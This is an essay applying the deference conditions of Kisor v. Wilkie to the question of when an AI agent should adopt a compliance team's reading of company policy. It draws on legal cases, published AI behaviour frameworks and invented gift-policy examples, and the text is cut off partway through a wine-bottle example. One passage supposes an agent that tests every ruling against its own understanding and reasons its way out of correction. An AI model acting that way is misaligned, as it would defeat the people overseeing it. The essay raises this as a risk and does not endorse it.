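# When should an AI agent adopt a compliance team's reading of company policy? The conditions of Kisor v. Wilkie as tests

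## Kisor v. Wilkie and deference to a rule-maker's reading of its own rules

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices listed the conditions under which a federal court should accept a government agency's reading of its own regulations, the rules it issues under powers Congress gives it by statute. When a dispute over a regulation reaches a court, the agency usually has its own reading, and the judges must decide how much weight to give it. Deference means accepting another's reasonable reading because of who gave it and how, even where the judges would have read the rule differently.

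A company that uses an AI agent faces a smaller version of the same question. An AI agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks for a company and must apply its written policies. A body with authority to adopt those policies, such as the board or an executive committee, writes them into force, and there is no reason to expect them to be clearer than federal regulations. When the compliance team tells the agent what a policy means or how it applies to a case, it issues a compliance ruling. The agent can comply, which is to act as told without accepting the reading, or it can adopt the ruling, which is to treat it as what the policy means. The conditions in *Kisor* were written for judges and agencies and have no legal force inside a private company, so applying them here is a proposal. They are still the most careful answer available to the question of when adopting a ruling makes sense.

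### A jar of pâté

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the lead opinion, illustrated the problem with several regulations, including one on airport security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires passengers to pack the liquids, gels and aerosols in their carry-on bags in containers of no more than about 3.4 ounces. Does a traveler have to pack a jar of truffle pâté that way? The rule clearly covers water and not pretzels, but pâté spreads without pouring, and a fluent speaker of English could classify it either way. As Kagan observed, settling the matter means asking why the TSA restricts liquids and whether a hijacker could use a pâté jar the way he might use a soda can. A security agency is better placed to answer those questions than a judge.

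The dispute arose in a real case, *Laba v. Copeland et al* (2016), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina. Remi Laba, a restaurant owner, had cleared security in New York with about $3,000 worth of truffle pâté, but TSA staff in Charlotte considered it a liquid or a gel. He argued, dipped his fingers in a jar and ate some to prove what it held, and police eventually arrested him. He sued over the arrest, so the judge didn't have to decide what pâté is, and called the question "neither clear nor relevant". Officers of one agency had apparently applied one rule in two ways, unless the New York officers didn't notice the jars, and no court decided which reading was right.

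The TSA decides for itself which items count as liquids. Its *What Can I Bring?* list has separate entries for solid and liquid chocolate. When a traveler complained online that guards had taken his peanut butter, the agency ruled that peanut butter is a liquid because it does not hold a shape of its own, according to WFAE's *TSA rules peanut butter is not a solid* (2023). *Kisor* is about how a judge reviewing such a ruling would choose between working out the meaning of "liquid" independently and accepting the TSA's reading.

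### The veteran's claim

James Kisor served with the Marines in Vietnam. In 1982 he applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for disability benefits, saying that a combat operation called Harvest Moon had left him with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The VA's psychiatrist noted his account of the battle but concluded that he did not have PTSD, and the VA denied the claim in 1983. In 2006 he asked the VA to reopen it. Given a new psychiatric report, the VA agreed that he had PTSD, but it paid him only from 2006. Kisor wanted payment from the date of his first application, which would have added more than twenty years of benefits.

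Kisor's retroactive benefits depended on the word "relevant" in a VA regulation. The department reconsiders an old claim, and can pay benefits back to the claim's original date, if it receives "relevant official service department records" that were missing from the file the first time. Kisor had found two service records that had been missing, both confirming that he took part in Harvest Moon. A single judge of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the VA, held that they were not relevant because the VA had rejected the 1982 claim for lack of a diagnosis and nobody had disputed that he was in the battle. Kisor replied that a record is relevant if it bears on any of the criteria for benefits, disputed or not.

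The Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal in 2017, spent little time on the regulation's wording. It noted that both sides claimed support in the plain language and that "neither party's position strikes us as unreasonable". It therefore found the regulation ambiguous and, because of that ambiguity, concluded that the Board's reading should govern unless plainly wrong.

On 26 June 2019 the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and sent the case back, for two reasons. First, the Federal Circuit had declared the rule ambiguous without seriously trying to work out its meaning, and the fact that both parties sound sensible doesn't establish that both readings are reasonable. Second, it had assumed that deference follows automatically once a rule is ambiguous, without asking whether this particular Board decision was the kind of reading that deserves it. The government's own lawyer had given grounds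 for doubt at oral argument, explaining that the Board's hundred or so members decide cases alone and issue roughly 80,000 decisions a year, none of which set precedent. The justices left the Federal Circuit to decide whether one of those decisions could represent the considered judgment of the whole department.

In the Federal Circuit's *Kisor v. McDonough* (2021), a modified version of an opinion first issued in August 2020, both parties now argued that "relevant" was unambiguous, but they gave it incompatible meanings. Two of the three judges sided with the government. Their main textual argument was that the regulation allows backdated payment only where an award rests at least partly on the newly found records, and an award cannot rest on a record that confirms an undisputed fact. They concluded that the word had one reasonable meaning, the Board's. Because they found no ambiguity, they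 did not defer to the Board, but Kisor still lost on the same reading as before. He petitioned the Supreme Court again, and it declined to hear him on 10 January 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. McDonough*.

Judge Reyna, the third member of the panel, dissented. He pointed out that the same three judges had unanimously found the text ambiguous in 2017, yet the majority now found it unambiguous. He also thought the majority should have applied the traditional principle that courts read doubtful veterans' benefit rules in the veteran's favor alongside the other interpretive tools, rather than only if those tools left some doubt.

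This episode can be read as the method working, since a harder look at the regulation did produce an answer. But it also means that a finding of ambiguity depends on how hard the reader tries and which interpretive tools the reader accepts. An AI agent asked to make such findings will face the same difficulty, which *Kisor* does not remove.

### From crushed stone to *Kisor*

The doctrine goes back to *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co* (1945), a Supreme Court case about a wartime regulation that capped a seller's price at the highest price it had charged in March 1942. A stone company had delivered crushed stone to a railway that month for 60 cents a ton, under a contract from the previous October. It also had a contract at $1.50 a ton with another buyer, who took no delivery in March. The federal price administrator said that the ceiling was 60 cents because delivery was what counted, and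 the justices agreed. They relied mainly on the regulation's own wording, "charged … for delivery", and then added that a bulletin from the administrator removed any doubt. But they also declared that an agency's reading has "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". Judges quoted that sentence more and more from the 1960s on, often without first reading the regulation as carefully as the justices had in 1945. After *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), in which the Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its overtime-pay rule, lawyers began to call the practice Auer deference. Kisor's lawyers asked the justices to abolish it. A majority kept it, chiefly out of respect for precedent, but conceded that the Court had sent "mixed messages" and that the 1945 formula, taken alone, made deference look automatic.

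### The order of the inquiry

To correct that impression, the Supreme Court set out what a judge has to do before deferring. Reduced to steps, the inquiry runs like this:

1. The judge reads the rule with all the ordinary interpretive tools, meaning its text, structure, history and purpose, and does so as thoroughly as if there were no agency to fall back on.
2. The judge asks whether more than one reasonable reading is left. If only one is left, that is what the rule means, and the agency's preference for another reading is beside the point. If several are left, the rule is genuinely ambiguous.
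3. The judge checks that the agency's reading is one of those left. The interpretive tools have a further use here, because they fix the range of reasonable readings even when they cannot pick a winner. Kagan stressed that an agency can fail this requirement.
4. The judge asks whether the reading is the agency's official position, issued by people and through a channel understood to speak for the agency on that matter.
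5. The judge asks whether the reading draws on the agency's substantive expertise, the knowledge it gains from its ordinary duties.
6. The judge asks whether the reading reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment. A reading devised to win a lawsuit or to defend something the agency has already done does not. Nor may a judge defer to a new reading that causes unfair surprise, meaning harm to people who reasonably relied on an earlier reading or a settled practice.

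The pâté case shows what each step tests. If the interpretive tools leave open whether pâté is a gel, a TSA ruling that it is one would fall within the range of reasonable readings, while a ruling that pretzels are gels would not, whoever signed it. A court would then ask whether the pâté ruling came from the agency, through a channel it uses for policy, or from one officer at a checkpoint in Charlotte. It would also ask whether the ruling rests on what the TSA knows about explosives, and whether someone thought it through or the agency produced it after the fact to justify taking Laba's jars.

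Under Kisor, a judge is supposed to form a view of the rule before giving the agency's reading any authority. This order matters because a plausible reading from an authority makes it easy to find a rule ambiguous. In 2017 the Federal Circuit already had the Board's reading, found it acceptable, and looked no further.

The justices described official position, expertise, and fair and considered judgment as "especially important markers" and said that this part of the inquiry "does not reduce to any exhaustive test". They worded some markers more firmly than others. A court cannot defer to a reading that did not come from the right people through the right channel. Expertise is more a matter of degree, since the case for deference "ebbs" as the subject moves away from the agency's usual work. A reading that contradicts an earlier one gets deference only rarely. Because the test is not exhaustive,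 a reading could satisfy every marker and still not earn deference because of some unlisted circumstance. A program that treated the markers as a checklist and returned "defer" whenever every box was ticked would therefore be more rigid than the law, and it could defer where a court would not.

### What a reading is worth without deference

An agency's reading that fails one of these conditions can still have persuasive weight, which is influence that comes only from the quality of its reasons. The Supreme Court called this the "power to persuade" in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in *Kisor*, quoted the factors from that case: how thoroughly the agency considered the question, whether its reasoning is valid, and whether it has been consistent over time.

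The difference between persuasive weight and Auer deference is easiest to see in a close case. Suppose a judge thinks reading A of a regulation is slightly better than reading B, both are reasonable, and the agency holds B. If the agency's reading has only persuasive weight, the judge applies A unless the agency's reasons change the judge's mind. If it earns Auer deference, the judge applies B, even while still thinking A is better. Gorsuch, who wanted to end the doctrine, argued that it matters only in such cases, because it changes nothing when judge and agency agree. Chief Justice John Roberts thought these cases uncommon, since the care, expertise and consistency that earn an agency deference mostly also make its reading convincing. He is probably right, but an AI agent that adopts compliance rulings will still sometimes apply a reading of the policy that it considers second best.

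### Which parts had five votes

Roberts's vote also determined how much of Kagan's opinion counts as the Court's. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. Wilkie*, he joined Parts I, II-B, III-B and IV, which contain the facts, the conditions for deference, the argument from precedent and the instructions to the Federal Circuit, giving those parts five votes. He did not join Part II-A, on why deference to agencies makes sense, or Part III-A, on why it is lawful, so those parts had only four votes. The other four justices agreed that the Federal Circuit's judgment could not stand but did not join Kagan's defense of the doctrine.

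The conditions are therefore binding law, but the full explanation behind them is not, because most of it has the support of only a plurality. The majority does adopt some of the reasoning in Part II-B, which relies on a presumption that Congress wants courts to defer to agencies on ambiguous rules and derives the official-position and expertise conditions from that presumption. The reasons matter a good deal when the conditions are applied outside a government agency.

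### A free conference pass

An invented case shows how the conditions apply inside a company. The company's policy bars employees from accepting gifts above $100 from vendors. It defines a gift as anything of value for which the employee gives no fair value in return, and value as retail price. An AI agent approves expenses and disclosures under the policy. A vendor offers a free $600 pass to its conference to a buyer in the company's purchasing department, who will give a talk there. The buyer discloses the offer, and the compliance team rules that the pass is a gift.

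Nobody disputes that the pass is a thing of value or that its retail price, $600, is more than $100. The dispute is whether the talk is "fair value in return". The buyer could say that conferences commonly let speakers in free because the talks are what other people pay to hear. The compliance team could say that the company pays for the buyer's working time, so the buyer personally gives up nothing, or that the vendor really wants the goodwill of someone who places orders. The definition of value doesn't obviously help, since the talk has no retail price.

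If the ruling meets the conditions, the agent adopts it and treats free passes for speakers as gifts from then on, including in cases the compliance team never sees, even if its own reading would have favored the buyer. Otherwise, the agent gives the ruling persuasive weight and applies whichever reading it then finds best supported. An agent that doubts the ruling can still withhold approval for this particular pass because the compliance team has told it to, and can refer the question of meaning to the policy owner, the person or body the company has made responsible for the policy's text. Complying affects one conference pass, which the buyer goes without or somebody pays $600 for. Adopting a mistaken reading would do more harm, because the agent would go on applying it to every speaker who files a disclosure.

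## The reasons for deference, and whether they hold inside a company

Whether an agent should ever adopt a compliance team's ruling depends on why anyone should defer to a rule-maker. Only four justices endorsed all of Justice Kagan's reasons for deference, but a majority of the Supreme Court agreed that judges should not defer where the reasons fail or other considerations outweigh them. Anyone who wants to use the conditions in a company therefore has to ask whether the reasons hold there.

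### Who handed over the power to interpret

Kagan's argument starts with Congress, which gives agencies the power to write regulations, knowing that some will be ambiguous. Congress almost never specifies whether the agency or the courts should resolve the ambiguity, so judges presume that the power to interpret a rule comes with the power to write it, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. Kagan thought Congress would want this because agencies know their own rules, have experience and answer to an elected president, and because a single interpretation is better than several.

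Gorsuch replied that Congress had already decided the matter in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Act requires judges to "determine the meaning" of agency action, and he took this to mean that they must interpret it themselves. Kagan answered that a judge can determine a meaning by asking whether the agency's reading is reasonable. Either way, a company has no equivalent of the Act, or of the constitutional guarantee of independent courts on which Gorsuch also relied. No statute requires an expense-approval agent to form its own view of the gifts policy. Much of the legal case against Auer deference therefore doesn't apply inside a company, where the important question is whether anyone actually delegated the power to interpret.

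Often nobody has given the compliance team the power to interpret company policy. If that power comes with the power to write policy, it belongs to the board or executive committee that adopts the policy, or to the policy owner acting for that body. The compliance team then has it only if someone delegated it. A compliance charter, the document in which a board sets out what its compliance function may do, might authorize the team to issue binding interpretations, or it might assign the team monitoring and training but not interpretation. A small company may have no charter.

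Nearly the same question arose in American private law in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold its plastics plants, and workers who stayed on under the new owner claimed severance pay. Firestone ran the severance plan and refused the claims based on its own reading of the plan. The Supreme Court held that courts should review such a refusal without deference unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to interpret the plan's terms. The Court took this rule from trust law, where courts defer to a trustee's reading of the trust if the trust gives the trustee the power to interpret it.

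*Kisor* presumes that an agency has interpretive power when Congress hasn't said who does, whereas under *Firestone* a plan administrator has it only if the plan grants it. The *Firestone* default fits a company better because a board can add a sentence to a charter at its next meeting, while Congress passes many statutes and rarely returns to one to say who should interpret the regulations made under it. Requiring that sentence is a small burden, and it makes someone decide whether to grant the power.

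An agent that insisted on a charter would go wrong in informal companies, where everybody treats compliance's answer as final and the policy owner is happy with that. It should also accept other evidence of compliance's authority to interpret the policy, such as a clause that sends questions of interpretation to compliance, or a settled practice that the policy owner knows about and accepts. If it finds no such evidence, it should treat compliance's ruling as persuasive but not binding.

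### What the author knows

Kagan wrote that if you don't know what a memo or an email means, you would probably ask the person who wrote it. She admitted that this argument has limits. One of her examples is a mine-safety rule that requires employers to report occupational diseases within two weeks of diagnosis, which leaves unclear whether a chest X-ray that scores above some level of opacity counts as a diagnosis. If the drafters never thought about X-rays, the agency has no intention on that point to describe, though it can still explain what the rule was for and how the drafters handled similar problems. The argument also weakens as years pass, especially if the agency has changed its reading in the meantime.

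Gorsuch thought the comparison with email was wrong. Regulations bind the public, so in his view what counts is how an ordinary reader would understand the words, whatever the drafters privately intended. He also wrote that because officials change, deferring to today's agency about an old rule is like asking whoever last used a computer to explain an old email sent from it.

His point about public meaning loses some of its force inside a company, because a company policy is rather like a memo. Its readers work for the same organization as its author and can ask questions, and the author can amend it without the public notice and comment that a federal regulation requires. But his point about the computer is stronger there. If the finance department or an outside law firm drafted the gifts policy before the company had a compliance team, the team reads the text as an outsider, just as the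 agent does. An agent with access to the earlier drafts and the board papers can use them directly as part of the policy's history. If the drafter still works at the company, somebody can ask her.

A compliance team that wrote the policy may know what a phrase was meant to cover. But if the team also gets the last word on unclear phrases, it has less reason to write clearly. Kisor's lawyers made this complaint about agencies. Kagan replied that there was no real evidence for it. She cited two scholars who knew of no regulation written vaguely for the sake of deference, one of whom had reviewed thousands of rules in government. She added that clear rules are easier to enforce, that regulated businesses push for precision, and that vague rules are more likely to lose in court or be reinterpreted by the next administration.

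Companies face less of this pressure. Employees also want clear rules, but courts seldom review how a company reads its own gifts policy, and no opposing party will take over the compliance team. So the incentive to write vague rules is probably stronger in a company than in an agency, though that too is a guess.

### Experience, and answering for the result

Kagan put more weight on the claim that many ambiguities are really policy questions. Federal disability rules require arenas to give wheelchair users lines of sight comparable to everyone else's. Whether that includes seeing over spectators who stand up depends partly on what it would cost to rebuild the seating and how much the view is worth. An agency can investigate, consult the people affected and look back over years of similar cases. Unlike federal judges, it also answers to the president, who answers to voters.

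Gorsuch accepted that judges should listen to experts, but only as they would consult a leading scholar of evidence law, without being bound by the answer. He argued that the agency should amend the rule if a new problem calls for a new policy choice.

Compliance teams often have relevant experience. With the free conference pass, the team might know that the vendor tends to hand out speaking slots just before its contracts come up for renewal, while the agent sees only a disclosure form with a name, a date and a price.

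An AI agent differs most from a judge in accountability, and that difference gives it a stronger reason to defer. Federal judges have life tenure so that they can rule against the government. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who also wanted to end the doctrine, compared them to baseball umpires, who do not defer to the Cubs manager's reading of the ground rules at Wrigley Field. An AI agent works for the company, which sets its instructions and can switch it off, so an employee who disputes an expense decision with an agent doesn't get a neutral judge. A chief compliance officer can lose her job over a reading that turns out badly, while the agent faces no such consequence. Where an ambiguity comes down to how much risk the company should run, a person who answers for the result should make the choice. This argument supports deferring to the policy owner and the board at least as strongly as to the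 compliance team.

Some writers have already applied administrative law to other questions about AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes "deference to audit" for courts that review government agencies' use of AI. Judges would ask whether the agency had subjected its AI systems to scrutiny and documented the results, rather than whether the AI-assisted reasoning was correct. A challenger could not win merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on the same body of law for lessons about delegating governance work to AI systems.

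Deference to audit has humans deferring to an organization that uses AI, which is the reverse of the problem here. The underlying idea still helps, because procedure is easier to check than judgment. An agent would struggle to tell whether the compliance team weighed a vendor's motives wisely, but it has a much better chance of finding out who signed the ruling, what reasons they gave and whether they consulted the policy owner.

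### One answer for everyone

Kagan's remaining reason for deference was uniformity. *Auer* concerned police captains who could not receive overtime if they were paid a salary. Their pay did not count as a salary if it was "subject to" disciplinary deductions. Four federal appeals courts held that a police manual allowing deductions was enough to meet that test, while two others required an actual practice that made deductions a realistic possibility. Kagan wrote that a rule of deference would have avoided most of this conflict if the Labor Department had published its reading earlier. Gorsuch answered that courts can produce a uniform and lasting reading themselves, whereas an agency can change its reading with each new president.

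Uniformity matters more when a company runs many copies of one agent, because the copies don't always agree. Their answers can vary with the wording of a disclosure, with the documents each copy retrieves, and sometimes by chance. Two buyers who speak at the same conference could get opposite decisions. If every copy adopts one ruling, that disagreement should mostly disappear, and the agents will also match the human managers who follow the ruling.

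But a shared reading also spreads mistakes. When appeals courts disagree about a regulation, each court's error is confined to its own region, and the disagreement is a sign that the question is hard. When copies of an agent adopt a mistaken ruling, they all make the same mistake, and nothing in their output shows that anyone doubted the ruling. This is a reason to check a ruling once, for all the copies, before any of them adopts it. Uniformity also doesn't settle whose reading to use, since a note from the policy owner would produce the same uniformity as a compliance ruling if every copy received it.

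### Adopting and complying

A judge who doesn't defer to an agency still decides the case. Kagan stressed that courts keep the final authority to approve or reject the agency's reading, and if a court had read "relevant" the way Kisor did, the VA would have had to apply that reading to his claim. An AI agent has no such authority. If it finds that the compliance team's ruling doesn't deserve deference and reads the policy differently, people with authority over it can still tell it what to do about the conference pass.

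So the agent faces two questions where the judge faces one. It must decide what to do now and what to treat as the meaning of the policy. If it only complies with the ruling on the free pass, it starts again from the board's text when another buyer discloses that a vendor will waive the fee for a training course in return for help running a workshop. If it adopts the ruling, it tells the second buyer that under the policy an employee who works on company time gives no fair value of her own. It also applies that reading to other workshops and to panel seats, and relies on it when interpreting other clauses that use the same phrase.

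Complying with an instruction, even a broad one, differs from adopting a reading of the policy. If the compliance team tells the agent to refuse all free speaker passes until further notice, the agent complies by refusing all of them, and the instruction requires nothing more. If the agent adopts the team's reading, it also applies that reading to every other case the policy's words cover.

### Whose instructions an agent follows

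The companies that build AI models have published their own rules on authority, and these affect what a compliance ruling can do. Under the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, a model should obey users and developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on it), except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a Chain of Command, in which every instruction has an authority level and the levels determine which instruction applies in a conflict. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels in the December 2025 edition as root, system, developer and user.

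Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) for its Claude models in January 2026. It uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who deploy Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should trust them in roughly that order. It should treat an operator much as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow odd instructions if a legitimate business reason is plausible. In the document's example, an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would go along with it. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

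Neither scheme has a level for a compliance team. Askell and Carlsmith assign operator or user status by a party's role in the conversation, not by what kind of entity it is, and they want Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands. The same ruling could therefore have any of three ranks for a Claude-based agent. It is an operator's instruction if the company puts it in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. It is a user's instruction if a compliance officer types it into a chat, unless the operator has given her more trust. If the agent finds it on the company intranet, it is only evidence of what the company wants.

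The board's policy may well reach the agent as a document too, and nothing in these schemes would then rank it above a ruling. The company has to supply the ranking. It could do so with one sentence in the system prompt that specifies which policies bind the agent, who may interpret them and which version prevails in a conflict. That sentence would also supply the kind of grant that *Firestone* requires of a benefit plan.

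Both companies also address unclear instructions. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully limiting real-world side effects. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible reading of what its principals want. If an operator has asked for replies only in formal English and a user writes in French, Claude should consider whether the operator cared about formality and didn't foresee French speakers. If the context doesn't help, Claude might reply formally in both languages. They want Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but not to ask needless questions during simple tasks.

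This is much closer to Kagan's advice to ask the author than to Gorsuch's focus on public meaning, and it suits instructions because a particular person gives them for a particular purpose. But a board policy also tells employees what they may do, and they have only its words to go by. An agent that reads policy the way it reads a system prompt may drift from what the board wrote toward what the compliance team seems to want.

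Lawyers have noticed that these documents resemble legal texts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines statutory interpretation for AI, and in a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed fidelity to the constitution's text and whether a body of "case law" might develop around it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objected that Anthropic's more specific guidelines lack clear sources and a clear order of rank. Companies that accumulate policies, FAQs and compliance emails have the same problem.

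### Should the agent simply obey?

One objection is that the compliance team's job is to tell people how policies apply, so an agent should do what the team says and leave the theory of interpretation to lawyers.

One argument for this view is that people must be able to correct AI systems. An agent that tests every ruling against its own understanding of the policy could reason its way out of any correction, perhaps sincerely believing that the ruling had failed a test. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training may leave a model with mistaken views or harmful values.

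Another argument for deference is that the agent's judgment is fallible. The Federal Circuit's judges had legal training, full briefing and plenty of time, yet two of them first found "relevant" ambiguous and later found it clear. An AI agent facing a buyer with a well-prepared argument for keeping his conference pass is unlikely to be more consistent. A rule of always adopting the compliance team's reading would at least be predictable, and the buyer could not argue the agent out of it.

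The objection is harder to sustain when a ruling contradicts the policy. Suppose the compliance team announces that the gift limit is now $1,000 for "strategic vendors", while the board's text sets a limit of $100 and has no such category. If the agent accepts this as what the policy means, the compliance team has amended a rule that only the board can amend. The majority in *Kisor* likewise refused to defer to readings that a regulation rules out, because an agency could otherwise make a new regulation "under the guise of interpreting" the old one. The board's members are human overseers too, and the policy is one way they control both the agent and the compliance team, so an agent that obeys compliance against the board's text puts the lower human authority above the higher one.

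Anthropic ranks its own documents in this way. Its specific guidelines must be consistent with its constitution, and if the two conflict, it has committed to revising the constitution rather than keeping inconsistent guidance. A company whose compliance team wants a $1,000 limit can likewise ask the board to change the number.

Most of the disagreement goes away once we separate complying with the compliance team from adopting its reading of the policy. Oversight requires the agent to comply, above all when someone tells it to stop or wait. Askell and Carlsmith define oversight as not undermining the people who act as a check on AI systems, and they distinguish it from blind obedience. In one of their examples, a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. The user keeps control without Claude having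 to agree, and the compliance team can likewise stop a payment whether or not the agent accepts its reading.

An agent's mistakes about rulings also matter less if it complies despite its doubts. If it wrongly doubts a sound ruling, it still follows the ruling in that case, and the main harm is an unnecessary question to the policy owner, which is less serious than adopting an unsound ruling. An agent that doubted too readily would send the policy owner too many questions, so the objection is right that some restraint is needed.

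The hard case is an order to approve, such as when the compliance team tells the agent to pass a $900 gift from a strategic vendor. Complying would break the board's rule, even if the agent keeps its own reading separate from its actions. Askell and Carlsmith recommend more caution toward instructions that loosen a model's limits than toward instructions that tighten them, and the same asymmetry makes sense here. The agent should hold the approval and refer the conflict to the policy owner. If someone in the company has authority to grant exceptions, that person can approve the gift in her own name, which leaves the board's $100 limit unchanged.

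## Genuine ambiguity and the range of reasonable readings

The first condition in *Kisor* is genuine ambiguity, which means that more than one reasonable reading remains after a court has used all the tools of interpretation. An AI agent can apply the same test to a company policy, but readers often mistake other problems for ambiguity.

### Difficulty, vagueness, silence and doubt

A difficult rule can still have one meaning. The Supreme Court warned judges not to "wave the ambiguity flag" just because a regulation baffled them on first reading, since careful work often resolves hard questions about complicated rules. A gifts policy with three cross-references may take a while to work out and still have only one reasonable reading.

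A vague word has clear cases and borderline ones. "Liquid" clearly covers water, for example, but pâté is a borderline case. Ambiguity therefore depends on the case as well as the wording, so an agent should ask whether the policy is ambiguous about a particular disclosure rather than search it for vague words.

Justice Kavanaugh treated open-ended terms such as "reasonable" and "feasible" separately. He thought that a regulation containing them gives the agency a choice among options, and that courts should let the agency make any reasonable choice. A clause that allows employees to accept "modest" hospitality works similarly. Interpretation alone can't produce a dollar limit from "modest", so the agent should find out who has authority to set one.

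A policy that doesn't mention a case is ambiguous about it only when some word in the policy has to apply to the case one way or the other. The invented gifts policy covers gifts from vendors and doesn't mention customers, so it doesn't restrict gifts from customers, and a compliance ruling that it does would extend the policy. The mine-safety rule about diagnosed diseases didn't mention chest X-rays, but it was ambiguous because an X-ray result either counted as a diagnosis or didn't, and an employer had to know which.

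An agent's doubt about what a policy means is weak evidence that the policy is ambiguous. An agent may hesitate over the gifts policy only because its search tool never retrieved the page of definitions. An agent's confidence is also weak evidence that the policy is clear, since an agent that has considered only one reading will be confident in it.

The justices also disagreed about how much ambiguity remains after careful reading. Justice Gorsuch called the picture of two equally persuasive readings "a fantasy", because judges use tie-breaking rules every day to settle on the best reading. Kavanaugh predicted that a judge who used every tool would almost always find a best reading and so have no need to defer. That prediction depends on what the judge asks. Almost any text has a best reading if the reader must pick one, but the majority asked whether the rule really has more than one reasonable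 meaning, and a second-best reading can be reasonable.

A company should instruct its agent to ask which readings a careful employee could defend from the documents, and then whether any of them fails on closer inspection. If the agent instead asks "What is the best reading of this clause?", it will nearly always get an answer and so will almost never find a policy ambiguous.

### Why this test comes first

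The *Kisor* majority justifies deference by saying that sometimes "the law runs out" and what remains is a policy choice. Experience and accountability are good reasons to let someone else make that choice, but not to let them replace an answer the text already gives. A reading of a clear rule can be official, expert and carefully considered and still be wrong, so an agent should check whether the rule is ambiguous before asking who issued the reading and how.

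The same interpretive work also sets the range of reasonable readings. The majority held agencies to the same standard of reasonableness for their own regulations as for statutes, although some lower courts had taken the 1945 phrase "plainly erroneous" to allow more leeway with regulations.

Because the documents determine which readings are reasonable, an agent should list the readings it finds reasonable before it looks at the compliance team's ruling. If the team's reading isn't on the list, the ruling may still be right, since the agent could have missed that reading. But the agent should check it against the documents as strictly as it checked the others.

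### Amazon's intangibles

*Amazon.com v. Commissioner* (2019), which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided soon after *Kisor*, shows how much a court can settle with the interpretive tools. Amazon reorganized its European business in 2005 and 2006, and a new European holding company had to pay for the "intangibles" Amazon contributed. Amazon reported this payment, which was taxable income in the United States, as about $255 million. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calculated it as about $3.6 billion.

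Most of the gap came from one definition. The Treasury's regulation listed 28 kinds of intangible asset, such as patents, trademarks and customer lists, and then added "other similar items". An item was similar if its value came from "its intellectual content or other intangible properties" rather than anything physical. The IRS thought this definition covered Amazon's goodwill, the experience of its workforce and even its culture of innovation. Amazon argued that the definition covered only assets a company can sell separately from the business.

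The judges found that the wording alone left the question open. All 28 listed items can be sold separately, which helped Amazon, but the regulation's explanation of "similar" didn't require that an item be separately sellable. The rest of the regulations somewhat favored Amazon, because they describe the intangibles that companies share as products of research and development, and goodwill isn't one. The IRS also relied on the regulations' stated purpose of preventing tax avoidance. The judges thought this argument was circular, since leaving goodwill out of the payment avoids tax only if the payment should have included it.

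The judges relied most on the drafting history. In 1988 an IRS study had proposed charging for the going-concern value of research facilities, meaning their value as working operations. Commenters objected, and the Treasury left it out of its next draft. In 1993 the Treasury asked the public whether to *expand* the definition to cover workforce, goodwill and going-concern value. The final rule of 1994 kept essentially the old definition, and the Treasury described its new wording for "similar items" as a clarification. The judges did not believe that a clarification had added items the Treasury had said would require an expansion.

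Amazon won, and the Tax Court's figure of about $779 million stood. The judges wrote only that text, structure and history left "little room" for the IRS's reading, and they gave a separate reason not to defer: taxpayers had no fair warning of it. The case isn't a perfect example of a rule with exactly one meaning. But a reader with only the final text would have called the definition ambiguous and found the IRS's reading reasonable.

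### The tools in company documents

Each interpretive tool has a counterpart in a company's files. For text, the agent uses the policy's own definitions and gives undefined words their ordinary meaning. For structure, it reads the rest of the policy, especially the exceptions, along with other policies on the same subject. If the company's travel policy told employees to accept free admission whenever they speak at an event, it would be hard to read the gifts policy as forbidding it. For history, the agent compares earlier versions and reads the approval papers, such as the memo that proposed the change to the board and the minutes of the meeting. Purpose usually appears in a clause near the top.

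Companies often keep little record of why they adopted a policy. Federal agencies publish their proposals and explain their final rules, whereas board minutes may record only that the directors approved the policy. An agent will therefore probably find genuine ambiguity more often than a court interpreting a federal regulation would. Relying on approval papers can also be unfair to employees, who have usually never seen them. The papers are better evidence when they support a reading that an employee could already have taken from the policy's words.

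Purpose clauses need care because of the problem the IRS ran into. Most gifts policies aim to prevent conflicts of interest, and that aim supports calling almost anything a gift. The agent can use purpose to choose between readings that the words allow, but not to add a reading that the words don't allow.

The compliance team's FAQs, training slides and earlier rulings don't belong among these materials. They are readings of the policy, and an agent that consults them at this stage gives the team's view weight before deciding whether it deserves any. An agent that searches the company intranet will tend to retrieve the FAQ together with the policy, so the company should store the team's readings where the agent can keep them separate from the policy.

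### The bottle and the pass

Suppose a vendor sends a buyer a bottle of wine that sells for $150 in shops, and the buyer gives nothing in return. The vendor paid $90 for it wholesale. The compliance team rules that "value" means what the vendor paid, so the bottle falls under the $100 limit and the buyer can keep it.

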